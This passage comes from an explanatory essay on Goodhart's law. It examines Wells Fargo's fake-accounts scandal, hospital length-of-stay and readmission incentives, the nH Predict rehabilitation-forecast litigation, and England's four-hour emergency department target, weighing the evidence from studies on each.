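Both totals count "potentially" unauthorised accounts, because the reviewers inferred a lack of consent from how customers had used the accounts. An account that received exactly the minimum deposit from another account and then went unused looks like simulated funding, but a customer may have opened it and lost interest. The bank's separate estimate of 528,000 unauthorised enrolments in online bill payment has the same weakness. Consumer Reports' *Wells Fargo Fake Account Fiasco Grows* reports that reviewers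 flagged customers who had made one minimal payment and never used the service again. The method can also miss unauthorised accounts, such as one that an employee opened without permission and the customer later decided to use.

About 190,000 of the 3.5 million accounts had incurred fees or charges. The bank refunded $6.1 million for them, or about $32 an account. The accounts also damaged some customers' credit ratings, and employees had misused the personal information of many customers who paid nothing.

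### Why the warnings did not lead to change

Wells Fargo had warning signs by 2002, when it discovered that almost an entire branch in Colorado had been gaming a sales campaign. In 2004, an internal investigator reported that such cases had risen from 63 in 2000 to a projected 680 that year. The investigator concluded that employees felt unable to meet their goals without cheating and feared losing their jobs if they missed them. Two other banks had greatly reduced dismissals for sales gaming by changing their incentive schemes, and the report recommended that Wells Fargo consider reducing or eliminating its sales goals. The chief auditor, a senior lawyer and personnel managers received the report, but the directors found no evidence that it reached anyone else.

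Wells Fargo treated each case of sales misconduct as the fault of the employee who broke the rules. It improved its training, detected more offenders and dismissed them. Auditors checked whether the system for catching offenders worked but did not investigate why there were so many. The bank's employment lawyers concentrated on the risk of lawsuits from dismissed employees. From about 2011 they recognised sales pressure as a root cause, but they underestimated the need to escalate the problem because they thought customers were unaffected. The bank also counted only fees and penalties as harm to customers, and until 2015 it wrongly believed that simulated funding caused none. Managers could therefore regard unauthorised accounts as an offence against the bonus scheme rather than against customers.

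In late 2013, after the Los Angeles Times had begun reporting on the sales culture, chief executive John Stumpf learned that the Community Bank was dismissing about 1,000 people a year, or 1% of its workforce, for sales violations. He took this as evidence that the other 99% were doing their jobs properly. Raphaelson found it "mind boggling" that the figure was so low.

But 1% was the share of employees the bank had caught. If it caught one offender in five, then 5% of the workforce was cheating in any given year. The detection rate is unknown, but the checks were lenient. In one investigation, the bank flagged only employees who had made at least 50 improper changes to phone numbers in three months. Annual figures also understate how many people were involved over time, because the bank dismissed different people each year and replaced them with new staff under the same pressure. Turnover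 in the division was at least 30% a year from 2011 to 2015.

The board knew even less. In May 2015 its risk committee asked for the total number of dismissals. A draft presentation included the 1% figure, but it was deleted during a conference call after the division's risk officer, with Tolstedt's support, apparently argued it was unreliable. The committee heard instead that 230 people had lost their jobs in one investigation. The bank's investigators had counted 1,229 departures for sales violations in 2013 and 1,293 in 2014. Directors first learned from the September 2016 settlement that the bank had dismissed about 5,300 employees since 2011.

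### What Stumpf and Tolstedt believed

Surrogation is the sincere habit of treating a measure as the goal, and researchers have also produced it in experiments. It fits Stumpf better than Tolstedt. Stumpf had spent his career at Norwest and Wells Fargo and had long promoted cross-selling. In May 2015, after the Los Angeles city attorney sued the bank, he wrote to a colleague that "right will win and we are right". He had little reason to pretend in a private email. But a month later he was discussing how incentives based purely on sales numbers could lead people to "cheat", and that summer he challenged Tolstedt to try managing without sales goals.

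Tolstedt understood the problem as early as 2004, when she warned Stumpf in an email that relying on one metric would produce "low value, unfunded bad cross sell" that added neither revenue nor loyalty. By 2012 regional managers were regularly telling her that the goals were too high and encouraged misconduct. That October her risk officer asked a colleague why Tolstedt was preparing a plan they knew was unattainable, and the colleague replied that she was "backed up against the wall due to the cross-sell metric". On this account, Tolstedt kept the goals high because investors expected the published figure to keep rising.

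The strongest evidence of concealment is how the bank handled an alternative measure. In January 2015 it told the SEC, which regulates what companies tell investors, that the ratio counted products "used" by customers, although executives knew that it included many unused ones. Later that year they developed a second ratio, "active cross-sell", which left out products that customers had not used. They considered publishing it but never did, partly because Tolstedt and others feared that investors would ask about past sales practices. That fear shows that they had not confused the measure with the goal.

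Some executives may have understood the problem and accepted it, rather than mainly trying to hide it. They called unwanted products "slippage" and compared them to a bread-maker that a shopper buys and never uses. According to many witnesses, Raphaelson thought it acceptable to sell ten poor accounts to gain one good one. On this view, chasing an imperfect measure would still advance the goal overall. This reasoning left out the harm to the ten customers with poor accounts, some of whom had never agreed to open one.

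Both main accounts come from parties with something at stake. The California State Assembly noted that the committee behind the directors' report included the board's chair, its vice-chair and the head of its risk committee. The directors published the report two weeks before shareholders voted on whether to keep them, and an influential adviser to shareholders was recommending the removal of all twelve who had served during the scandal, so they had good reason to stress that managers had misled them. The US Department of Justice negotiated its statement with the bank. Tolstedt, who appears in it as "Executive A", was not a party to that agreement, and she had declined, on her lawyers' advice, to be interviewed for the directors' report.

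The two accounts also differ about her motives. The directors thought she and her risk officer probably withheld information so they could deal with the problem on their own terms. According to the statement the bank admitted, she also wanted investors to keep relying on the ratio. The emails and the unpublished second ratio support the harsher account, at least from 2012 on.

### Penalties and the limit on assets

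On 8 September 2016, Wells Fargo agreed to pay $185 million to settle with the Los Angeles city attorney, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the bank's main regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). It also agreed to pay customers $5 million, according to Reuters' *Wells Fargo’s long road to lifting $1.95 trillion asset cap* (2025). The bank's shares fell sharply three times afterward, and it lost about $7.8 billion in market value.

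In February 2020, the bank agreed to a larger settlement of $3 billion to end criminal and civil investigations. Of this, $500 million went to the SEC for investors who had lost money, as Paul, Weiss' *Wells Fargo Reaches Resolutions with DOJ and SEC for $3 Billion* explains. The bank admitted conduct that amounted to identity theft and creating false records. Prosecutors agreed not to charge it if it complied with the three-year agreement.

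The board dismissed Tolstedt and four other Community Bank executives for cause and took back or withheld more than $180 million in pay from senior leaders. Stumpf, who resigned in October 2016, lost about $69 million in pay, and Tolstedt about $66 million. In January 2020 the OCC banned Stumpf from banking for life, and he agreed to pay a $17.5 million penalty. Tolstedt pleaded guilty in 2023 to obstructing a bank examination and received three years' probation.

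Wells Fargo ended product sales goals for its branches on 1 October 2016. It raised basic pay and tied bonuses to customer service and long-term relationships. It also began emailing customers shortly after an account was opened in their name, so that they could report any account they had not requested. However, this check only works if the bank has the customer's real email address, and employees had entered false contact details on millions of accounts.

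In a February 2018 order, the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond the roughly $1.95 trillion in assets it held at the end of 2017 until it improved its governance and risk management. The cap put pressure on the whole bank, including its shareholders, rather than just the branches. The Federal Reserve lifted it more than seven years later, on 3 June 2025, after outside reviewers and its own staff had assessed the bank's changes, but left the rest of the order in force (Federal Reserve, 2025).

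The Federal Reserve (2026) ended the remaining requirements on 5 March. By then the bank had about $2.1 trillion in assets (Wells Fargo, 2026). It had no public consent orders for the first time in at least 15 years, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Wells Fargo Free of Consent Orders for First Time in 15 Years* (2026). But National Mortgage News' *Wells Fargo fully sheds Fed's massive 2018 enforcement order* counted one open public enforcement action of another kind.

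## Hospitals and length of stay

Length of stay is the number of days a patient spends in hospital. Managers, insurers and governments use the average as a measure of efficiency. The real goal is for patients to recover without using more hospital care than they need. A shorter stay can be a benefit in itself, because the patient gets home and somebody else gets the bed, whereas an unused bank account was worth nothing to a Wells Fargo customer. But a shorter stay can also mean that the hospital sent the patient home too soon, and the number of days doesn't distinguish between the two cases.

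According to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, the case for measuring length of stay is that a shorter stay, all else being equal, costs less and moves care to cheaper settings, while a long one may mean that a patient is waiting for a place in rehabilitation or a nursing home. The OECD also warns that some patients leave too early. In 2023 the average stay for acute care was 6.5 days across 36 countries, ranging from 4.7 in Türkiye and Mexico to 15.7 in Japan. Much of that gap probably comes from habit and organisation rather than from how ill the patients are.

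### A fixed payment for each diagnosis

Medicare, the federal insurance programme that mainly covers Americans aged 65 and over, used to reimburse hospitals for the cost of treating each patient. A longer stay cost more and so brought in more money. As the bills rose, Congress introduced a prospective payment system in 1983. Medicare then sorted patients into 467 diagnosis-related groups (DRGs) and paid a fixed sum for each patient in a group, adjusted for local wages and for the cost of teaching doctors.

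Suppose Medicare pays $8,000 for one kind of hip fracture, and a ten-day stay costs the hospital exactly that. Surgery and most of the tests come early, so the last three days might cost only $400 each. Under the old rules, sending the patient home after seven days would have cut both the hospital's costs and its payment by $1,200. Under the new rules, the payment stays at $8,000 and the hospital keeps the $1,200. Hospitals could therefore make money from every day they cut, even though Medicare never told them how long a patient should stay.

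Payment by diagnosis also means that a hospital earns more if it records a patient as sicker, a practice called upcoding when it is deliberate. In their review *Diagnosis-Related Group Payment Systems and Hospital Efficiency, Quality, and Coding Behavior*, Mahgoub, Aljaber and colleagues (2026) cite an analysis of about 37.9 million discharges in five American states between 2011 and 2019. The analysis attributed up to two thirds of the growth in the most expensive categories to changes in how hospitals coded patients rather than in how sick the patients were, at a cost of about $14.6 billion in 2019 alone. Some of this may be innocent, since better record-keeping also makes patients look sicker.

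### What the RAND studies found

Critics of the 1983 reform expected hospitals to discharge patients "quicker and sicker", and expected some of those patients to die. RAND, an American research organisation, and the University of California, Los Angeles, began a four-year evaluation in 1985. They published the results as eight articles in the medical journal JAMA on 17 October 1990. *A Summary of the Effects of DRG-Based Prospective Payment System* (Davies, Allen and colleagues, 1990) reprints the articles together.

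A controlled experiment was impossible because the new payments reached the whole country at once. *Effects of Medicare's Prospective Payment System on the Quality of Hospital Care* (Draper, Rogers and colleagues, 2006) reports that researchers instead compared Medicare patients from 1981 and 1982 with others from 1985 and 1986. The patients came from 300 hospitals in California, Florida, Indiana, Pennsylvania and Texas, and all had one of five dangerous conditions: heart failure, heart attack, pneumonia, hip fracture or stroke. The full data set covered 16,758 patients, and the article on outcomes used 14,012 of them. The researchers read the medical records closely enough to adjust for how sick each patient was on admission, because otherwise a change in the kind of patient a hospital admitted could have looked like a change in the quality of its care.

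*Comparing Outcomes of Care Before and After Implementation* (Kahn, Keeler and colleagues, 1990) reported that the average stay fell by 24%. Deaths in hospital fell from 16.1% to 12.6%, but this drop overstates the reform's benefit, because patients who leave earlier have less time to die in hospital. Counting deaths within a fixed period after admission avoids this problem. After adjustment for sickness, 30-day mortality fell by 1.1 percentage points, and 180-day mortality barely changed, from 29.6% to 29.0%. Much of the apparent improvement in hospital deaths was therefore probably a change in where and when people died.

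The harm that did appear was in patients' condition at discharge. The share discharged in an unstable condition rose by 3 percentage points, or 22%, from roughly one patient in seven to one in six. The number who went straight home while unstable rose by 43%. Of the unstable patients, 16% died within 90 days, compared with 10% of the stable ones.

These findings are compatible with steady mortality. If instability had caused the whole six-point difference in deaths, three more unstable discharges per hundred patients would have meant 0.18 more deaths per hundred, or about two per thousand. Unstable patients were probably sicker to begin with, so the true increase was likely smaller. With about 7,000 patients in each period, the study could not have reliably detected an increase that small, particularly while hospital care was improving for other reasons.

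In *Quality of Care Before and After Implementation of the DRG-based Prospective Payment System*, Rogers, Draper and colleagues (1990) found that hospital treatment had begun to improve before the payment reform and continued to improve after it. After analysing trends over time and subgroups of patients and hospitals, they concluded that the reform had not affected mortality but had made patients more likely to go home unstable. RAND's researchers recommended checking more systematically whether patients were ready to leave.

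Part of the saving came from shifting care to others. *Posthospital Care Before and After the Medicare Prospective Payment System* (Neu and Harrison, 1988) linked Medicare's hospital bills to its bills for nursing and home care, and found that this later care was replacing the last few days in hospital. Medicare paid for some of it. Families looking after medically unstable relatives provided the rest, and their work did not appear in any hospital's figures.

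RAND had found readmissions unchanged for each of the five conditions, but a study from the National Bureau of Economic Research was less reassuring. *The Incidence of Adverse Medical Outcomes Under Prospective Payments* separated the effect of no longer paying hospitals for additional treatment from the effect of changing the average price they received. It linked the end of payment for additional treatment to a rising trend in readmissions. Where prices had fallen, more of the deaths occurred in hospital or soon after discharge, but the difference in mortality disappeared within one or two years. That suggests some patients died sooner, though not by more than a year or two. This is still a real loss for a very ill patient of 85, and a study that counted deaths only at two years would miss it.

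### Whether shorter stays bring patients back

Popular lists of Goodhart's law cases often include hospitals that aim for shorter stays and end up with more emergency readmissions. One widely read version relies on a self-published blog post. The story is plausible, but larger studies have found only moderate support for it.

Mahgoub and colleagues looked for studies, published between 2010 and July 2025, that compared payment by diagnosis with another payment system. Six met their criteria. Stays shortened in England and in two Chinese cities, but not systematically in Germany. Two studies measured readmissions. In 29 hospitals in Meishan, stays shortened by 0.56% a month during the first two years of reform, and readmissions within 30 days did not change significantly. In Beijing, stays for neurological patients fell by almost a day and readmissions also fell, although the hospitals may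 have been choosing easier patients.

The reviewers rated the certainty of this readmission evidence as very low. The earlier pooled analyses they quote disagree about readmissions. One found that stays were about 8% shorter under payment by diagnosis and readmissions 1.36% higher, while another found no significant change in readmissions. The effect on care after hospital is clearer. Palmer, Agoritsas and colleagues found in *Activity-Based Funding of Hospitals and Its Impact on Mortality, Readmission, Discharge Destination* (2014) that this kind of payment increased discharges to post-hospital care by about 24%, much as Neu and Harrison had seen in the 1980s.

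A change in payment affects many things besides length of stay, so studies that compare lengths of stay are a more direct test. *Associations between reduced hospital length of stay and 30-day readmission rate*, by Kaboli and colleagues, covers all 129 acute-care hospitals of the US Department of Veterans Affairs from 1997 to 2010. The average stay fell from 5.44 days to 3.98, and 30-day readmissions fell from 16.5% to 13.8%, according to Becker's Hospital Review. Yet hospitals whose stays were shorter than expected for their patients had more readmissions. HealthDay reports that the risk rose by 6% for each day a patient left too early.

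Both results can be true, because hospitals in general were getting better at treating people quickly, while some discharged patients sooner than was safe. Kaboli and his colleagues suggested looking for a length of stay below which further cuts start to increase readmissions.

In *Future impacts of colectomy healthcare pathways on quality of care*, Sanchez, Mercier and colleagues (2026) studied 42,603 stays in French hospitals between 2014 and mid-2016 by patients who had part of the colon removed because of cancer. The relationship between length of stay and readmission was J-shaped, with a turning point at about five days. Below five days, each additional day was associated with a 1.6 percentage point lower probability of readmission, so a three-day stay carried about 3 points more risk than a five-day one. That is a large difference when the average risk was 9.1%. Above five days, longer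 stays were associated with more readmissions.

This closely matches Manheim and Garrabrant's extremal variant. The median stay was ten days, so most French patients were well above the turning point, and a hospital could have cut its average a lot before reaching the range where shorter stays looked harmful. If readmissions held steady as stays fell from ten days to seven, a manager would have had no warning of what might happen at three.

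The J-shape does not prove that long stays cause readmissions, because complications both keep people in hospital and bring them back. Sanchez and colleagues also excluded patients who died, so their curve cannot rule out deaths after a very short stay.

Differences in patients' illnesses can even reverse the apparent relationship between length of stay and readmission. *Predicting 30-day readmission using DRG-based hospitalization data* found that, in one large hospital's raw figures, readmitted patients had shorter stays than other patients. After adjustment for diagnosis group and other factors, longer stays were associated with more readmissions. Quoting only the raw figures would therefore give misleading support to the popular story that shorter stays lead to more readmissions.

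How a hospital shortens stays matters at least as much as how much it shortens them. Enhanced recovery programmes prepare patients before surgery, use less invasive techniques, and get people eating and walking sooner afterwards. In the French data, hospitals with such programmes had shorter stays (11.4 days on average, against 12.5 overall) and fewer readmissions (7.9%, against 9.3% elsewhere). For spinal surgery, *Optimising postoperative spine outcomes* pooled 79 studies with 17,627 patients and found that stays were 1.55 days shorter with these programmes and the risk of readmission was lower. These patients left sooner because they recovered sooner, whereas a hospital that simply discharges people on day four instead of day six can lower its average just as much without anyone healing faster.

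Some patients need little or no hospital stay. *Same-Day Discharge After Left Atrial Appendage Closure and Early Readmissions* examined a procedure that seals a small pouch in the heart where clots can form. In a national American database, patients who went home the same day were readmitted about as often as those who stayed overnight. Those who stayed two days or more were 72% more likely than the overnight group to be readmitted within 30 days, presumably because doctors had kept sicker patients longer. Hirani, Podder and colleagues (2025), in *Strategies to Reduce Hospital Length of Stay*, list premature discharge and readmission among the risks of shortening stays. Readmission is a risk, but the evidence does not support the popular view that it regularly follows shorter stays.

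### The readmission penalty and deaths from heart failure

Under payment by diagnosis, a hospital saved money by discharging a patient too early, and it could often collect a second payment if the patient came back. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 added what amounts to a paired measure to discourage this. Since October 2012, Medicare has cut its payments to hospitals whose patients return within 30 days more often than expected for people of their age and health. The penalty first covered heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia. The maximum was initially 1% of a hospital's basic Medicare payments for inpatients, and it reached 3% two years later. France has been testing bundled payments that work in a similar way. The lump sum covers the average risk of readmission, and the hospital receives nothing extra if a patient returns with complications.

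But the 30-day readmission rate is also only a measure. A hospital can lower it by arranging better follow-up or by refusing to readmit patients who need a bed. A patient who dies at home within the 30 days does not count as a readmission. This matters most for heart failure, because patients often deteriorate suddenly and survive only if treated quickly.

Ankur Gupta and colleagues argued in JAMA Cardiology in 2018 that the penalty had caused deaths. They followed 115,245 Medicare patients with heart failure at 416 hospitals. After adjustment for risk, 30-day readmissions fell from 20.0% before the programme to 18.4% once penalties were in force, while mortality rose from 7.2% to 8.6% at 30 days and from 31.3% to 36.3% at one year. If the penalties caused both changes, there were about 14 additional deaths within a month for every 16 readmissions avoided.

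Deaths after discharge were already rising, so a before-and-after comparison alone cannot support that reading. Rishi Wadhera and colleagues, in JAMA the same year, allowed for the earlier trend in a much larger set of Medicare records. Deaths within 30 days of discharge for heart failure had risen by 0.27 percentage points between two periods before Congress passed the law, then rose by 0.49 points after it passed and by another 0.52 points after the penalties started. The increase beyond the old trend was roughly a quarter of a point at each step, or between two and three deaths per thousand discharges. It was concentrated among patients who had not been readmitted, which could mean that hospitals were turning away people who needed care or that more patients were choosing to die at home.

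In contrast, Rohan Khera and colleagues, also in 2018, found that the death rate in the month after discharge for heart failure rose from 7.4% in 2006 to 9.2% in 2014, but the rate of increase did not change when the programme was announced or when it began. An earlier paper by Kumar Dharmarajan and colleagues compared trends in readmissions and mortality across hospitals. If avoiding readmissions killed patients, the hospitals that cut readmissions most should have had the worst mortality trends, but the correlation between the two trends for heart failure was 0.066, which is close to zero, with a slight tendency for hospitals to improve on both.

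That comparison is the best evidence against a large effect. It cannot exclude a small one, since well-run hospitals may improve at everything and so mask harm at others. Changes in who gets admitted could also explain the rise. If doctors increasingly treat mild heart failure outside hospital, the patients who are admitted will be sicker, and billing records capture only part of the difference. Gupta's figures alone are too weak to show that the penalty caused the rise, but a rise of the size that Wadhera's group estimated remains possible.

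### Whether hospitals waited until day 31

A sharp cut-off at 30 days, like England's four-hour limit in emergency departments, raises the suspicion that staff time their decisions to meet it. Nautilus' *Are Healthcare Metrics Hurting Healthcare?* (2018) asserts that hospitals "simply delayed readmissions to day 31" and that more patients died as a result. The essay gives no data for either claim and presents the disputed increase in deaths as settled.

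If the practice were common, readmissions would dip just before the 30-day limit and jump on day 31. Gupta's results are too coarse to show such a jump. Readmissions were down by 1.6 percentage points at 30 days but by only 0.9 points at one year, so some of the patients who avoided an early return probably came back later. Good follow-up care that postpones a crisis by three months would produce the same pattern. The results therefore make delay plausible, but they don't show that hospitals put off readmissions until day 31.

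There is better evidence for another way around the measure, in which hospitals treat returning patients in the emergency department or keep them for observation without formally admitting them. Neither counts as a readmission. Wadhera and colleagues reported in the BMJ in 2019 that both kinds of visit had increased, and that patients' total returns to hospital within 30 days had risen while readmissions fell. Many of these patients may have needed only a few hours' care, but the fall in the official rate still overstated how many people had stopped coming back.

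### When a forecast becomes the target

Many older patients spend some weeks in a nursing facility for rehabilitation after leaving hospital. For members of Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to traditional Medicare, an insurer decides how much of this care to cover. The government pays the insurer a set amount per member, so the insurer keeps less of it for each additional day of rehabilitation it covers. Insurers now have the same incentive to shorten care that hospitals were given in 1983.

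UnitedHealth, the largest of these insurers, owns naviHealth, which built a tool named nH Predict. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) reports that the tool compares a new patient with a database of about six million others and predicts how many days of care the person should need. This is a sensible planning aid, because a family that expects a grandmother home in three weeks can start looking for a carer now.

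According to Potter, a former insurance executive who now campaigns against the industry's practices, internal naviHealth documents show that the company set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the predicted number of days, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. The news outlet STAT first reported these documents.

For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. No forecast of an individual's recovery is that accurate, because two people of the same age with the same fracture can heal at very different speeds. If the company applied the target to an average over many patients, the margin was less absurd, but a case manager with one slow patient would still have needed to shorten other patients' stays to compensate.

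The target also made the forecast's accuracy a poor measure of its quality. Once staff can end a stay on the predicted day, the prediction comes true whether or not the patient is ready to leave. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, this is a causal failure. The problem could also get worse over time, because if the shortened stays later entered the database, the tool would underestimate how much care patients need.

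In October 2024, the majority staff of the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported on how the largest Medicare Advantage insurers handled requests for post-hospital care. The staff found that UnitedHealthcare, UnitedHealth's insurance arm, had refused 10.9% of these requests in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022. The figures came from the company's own records, so the rise is well established. They do not show how much of the rise was due to nH Predict or how many of the refused patients needed the care.

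### The Lokken lawsuit

The estate of Gene Lokken sued UnitedHealth in a federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. Lokken was 91 when he fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family disagreed with the decision and paid for nearly a year of care themselves, until he died. Payerchin reported in *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients’ health insurance coverage, lawsuit says* (November 2023) that the case might cover thousands of people across 21 states.

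The complaint alleges that UnitedHealth knowingly relied on a flawed algorithm, nH Predict, in place of doctors' judgement. The company replies that the tool does not make coverage decisions and only helps staff and families plan care. Both statements could be literally true if employees make the decisions but are under orders to agree with the tool.

The 90% "error rate" that headlines often give for the tool covers only refusals that patients appealed. According to the complaint, only about 0.2% of patients appealed, and about 90% of those won. Of 10,000 refusals, then, about 20 would be appealed and 18 reversed. Those 20 are unlikely to be typical, because people with strong cases and determined relatives are the most likely to appeal. The true share of wrong refusals could be far below 90%, and it can't be calculated from the appeals.

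Appeals should act as a check on a bad target, but they can hardly restrain anyone when they reach only one case in 500. Patients appeal more often across Medicare Advantage as a whole. Potter reports that in 2023 they appealed about 12% of 3.2 million refusals and won more than 80% of those appeals.

In February 2025 the court dismissed several of the claims but let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. By late September 2026, according to Potter, the plaintiffs had forced the company to turn over internal information. Humana, another large insurer that used nH Predict, faces a similar suit. The plaintiffs' victories are procedural, because a judge who lets a claim continue decides only whether the alleged facts would break the law if they were true. The internal records may help settle whether they are true, particularly if they show how often case managers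 kept a patient in care past the predicted day and what happened to the managers who did.

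## England's four-hour limit in emergency departments

Since 2004, England's National Health Service (NHS) has expected its accident and emergency (A&E) departments to admit, transfer or discharge nearly every patient within four hours of arrival. The real goal is prompt and safe emergency care. The measure is the share of patients who leave the department within four hours, and the target is a minimum share, originally 98% and now 95%. Hospitals gamed the target in several well-documented ways. Yet Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, estimated that in a single year the target saved 17,800 people who would otherwise have died within a month of their visit.

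### Why the government chose a time limit

The government announced the limit in 2000. Gruber and colleagues quote a nurse who remembered patients lying on trolleys for 12 hours, and finding some of the evening's patients still there the next morning. Time was reasonable to measure because delay is dangerous for someone with a stroke or sepsis, and because time is much easier to measure than the quality of a diagnosis.

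Ministers at first wanted nobody to stay longer than four hours. Wyatt (2019) recounts in *Waiting Times and Attendance Durations at English Accident and Emergency Departments* that doctors objected that some patients are safer under close observation in A&E, and the government settled on a target of 98% of patients. In 2010 it lowered the target to 95% to leave more time for complex investigations. Performance dropped to the new level at once and stayed there for two years. Managers told Gruber's team that they aimed for the highest share they could reach every day, but the drop suggests that many hospitals aimed to do just enough to meet the target.

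Managers were under severe pressure to meet the limit. From 2001 the Department of Health published a star rating for each NHS organisation, based on about 50 kinds of target, and managers of poorly rated ones risked public shaming and dismissal. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, called the system "targets and terror" and compared it with Soviet planning. In 2011–12 a hospital that missed the 95% target in any week also paid a fine equivalent to $300 for each patient who overstayed, although it earned only about $140 for treating an average one. Many departments installed screens that highlighted patients as they approached the limit. One medical student wrote that after three hours a patient's name lit up "like a Christmas tree", and that managers began to appear half an hour later.

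### What hospitals did to meet it

In 2002, 23% of patients spent more than four hours in A&E. By spring 2004, the official figure was 5.3%. In 2004–05, hospitals reported that 96% of patients had left within four hours, but only 77% of patients surveyed said they had. People are poor judges of how long they waited, so manipulation may not explain the whole gap. The survey figure had risen from 69% two years earlier, which suggests some of the improvement was real.

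Records of when patients left A&E show the influence of the deadline. A 2005 study by Locker and Mason found that departures peaked just before four hours, and Straight Statistics' *Whiling away the hours in A&E* describes a large national spike at the same point in 2007–08. Some hospitals had no last-minute rush because they dealt with most patients well before the deadline, but at others a substantial proportion of patients left in the final ten minutes. Gruber's team found the spike again in 2011–13, but not in comparable data from a large American hospital without the limit.

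A spike alone cannot distinguish staff who hurry from staff who alter the record. Bevan and Hood collected more direct evidence of gaming:

- Some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside until they were confident of seeing them within four hours. The crews could not answer other calls in the meantime, and at least one such delay was linked to a death.
- Under a separate target, patients had to reach a bed within 12 hours of an emergency admission. Some hospitals put trolleys in hallways and reclassified them as beds.
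- Doctors told the British Medical Association that hospitals had drafted in extra staff and cancelled operations during the period when the government was measuring performance.

Nobody audited the figures systematically, so this evidence came from scattered inquiries and surveys. Bevan and Hood therefore concluded that the size of the real improvement was unknown.

Falsification seems to have been rare by 2011. If staff record times honestly, the last digit of a stay in minutes should be 0 as often as 7. Gruber's team used this test to estimate that staff had miscoded less than 1% of records. The test can't detect invented times if their last digits are suitably varied. However, 23% of hospitals missed the target by less than two percentage points in 2011–12, and hospitals willing to falsify freely would be unlikely to have missed it so narrowly when meeting it would have avoided a fine.

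### Estimating what would have happened without the deadline

Gruber and his co-authors used the spike to judge the limit's effects. Their method, called bunching analysis, comes from research on taxpayers whose incomes cluster at tax thresholds. Economists often compare places with and without a policy, or the years before and after it, but they could do neither here because the limit applied to all of England and nobody had systematically recorded waits before 2004.

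The study used records of 24.7 million visits to 184 major emergency departments between April 2011 and March 2013 to count how many patients left in each ten-minute interval after arrival. It assumed that the deadline did not affect patients who left within three hours or after six hours and 40 minutes. A smooth curve fitted to those two groups estimated how many patients would have left in each interval in between without a deadline. The study set the later boundary so that the surplus of departures above the curve before four hours equalled the shortfall below it afterwards.

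Estimating the effect on deaths required another step, because the deadline also changed which patients left before four hours. Suppose 100 patients leave during the fourth hour. Sixty would have left then anyway, and 40 would have stayed longer without the deadline. If the death rate without the deadline would be 2% for the 60 and 4% for the 40, the expected rate for all 100 is 2.8%. If the actual rate is 2.4%, the deadline has cut the death rate by 0.4 percentage points, or about 14%.

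### Shorter stays, more admissions and fewer deaths

Gruber and colleagues also estimated a reduction of 0.4 percentage points, or 14%, in actual deaths within 30 days. The deadline shortened stays by an average of 21 minutes for patients in the affected range, and by 59 minutes for those whose stays it cut from over four hours to under four. The version they published in 2023 gives the same headline figures.

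After a year, the reduction in deaths was 3.1%. This is smaller than the reduction after a month mainly because many more of these patients die within a year, so a similar number of lives saved is a smaller percentage of the deaths.

The deadline also distorted medical decisions. Doctors ordered about 5% more tests, and the share of patients they admitted rose by 4.6 percentage points, or 12%. Days spent in hospital and procedures did not rise significantly, so many of these admissions seem to have been "placeholders" that stopped the four-hour clock. The government still had to pay for them, and spending rose by about $129 per patient, or 5%. That is $43,000 for each year of life saved if the benefit lasts one year, well below the usual American benchmark of $100,000 and close to the top of Britain's range.

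The extra admissions might also have saved lives, so the researchers compared groups of patients. The deadline shortened stays most for the most serious diagnoses. Deaths also fell most for these diagnoses, although admissions did not rise more than for others. When wards were full, the deadline led to fewer extra admissions but reduced deaths by about as much. Shorter stays therefore explain the fall in deaths better than extra admissions do, though the researchers acknowledge in their VoxEU summary that these comparisons don't prove cause. The causes of death also fit this explanation. Deaths from strokes, lung disease and heart disease fell, while deaths from cancer, where an hour in A&E should make little difference, did not change significantly.

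### How far to trust the estimate

The result depends heavily on the assumption that patients who left earlier because of the target were otherwise like those who still stayed past four hours. That assumption is open to doubt because the government had lowered the target to 95% so that doctors could keep patients who needed longer. If doctors kept the most unstable patients, those who left earlier would have been more likely to survive anyway, and the study would overestimate how many lives the deadline saved.

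The researchers checked this by comparing characteristics that the deadline could not have changed. Patients moved forward were similar in age and were about as likely to have arrived by ambulance. Their recorded past illness was slightly worse, which would make the estimate too low. A typical department had only three or four patients near the limit at any moment, so staff had few to choose between. These checks are reassuring, but hospital records may not show that a patient has suddenly become unstable.

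The size of the effect is another reason for caution. The average reductions in time of 21 and 59 minutes imply that staff moved a little over a third of the patients in the affected range. If those patients received the whole benefit, leaving an hour sooner cut their risk of death by roughly one percentage point. HealthExec's *Patients waiting 5-plus hours in the ED before hospital admission* reports a later study of more than five million patients in England, which found one extra death for every 82 people admitted six to eight hours after arrival. That is an increase of 1.2 percentage points, but for a much longer delay and a sicker group. The later study supports the view that delay is dangerous, but the true reduction in deaths may well be smaller than 14%.

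The estimate also covers only what would happen if the deadline disappeared overnight while staffing and equipment stayed the same. It does not measure the effect of introducing the policy, which also led hospitals to hire staff and install new computer systems. *Who breaches the four-hour emergency department wait time target?* reports that similar limits in Australia and New Zealand had some benefits for patients, but describes the effect on English patients' health as disputed.

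### How a gamed target can still help

Staff in the same department can respond to a deadline in several ways. If ten patients are approaching four hours, staff might treat five faster, admit three who could have gone home, and record false times for the other two. All ten count as successes. Faster treatment may save a life, the unnecessary admissions take up beds, and the false times help nobody. The measure overstates the improvement, but patients as a group are still better off if faster treatment does more good than the unnecessary admissions do harm.

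Time in A&E affects health directly, so hospitals that met the four-hour limit by treating people faster improved both the measure and the goal. Recording a false time or relabelling a hallway trolley as a bed is a causal failure in Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, because it improves the figure without getting anyone treated sooner.

The mortality study could not count some of the people harmed. It measured time from when a patient entered the department, so it missed time spent in an ambulance outside, as well as anyone who died waiting for an ambulance stuck in that queue. Inside the department, staff with several patients near the limit made some new arrivals wait longer. *Innovations to reduce demand and crowding in emergency care* also describes how departments referred complex stitching elsewhere, which gave their trainee doctors less practice.

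### What the Francis inquiry blamed at Mid Staffordshire

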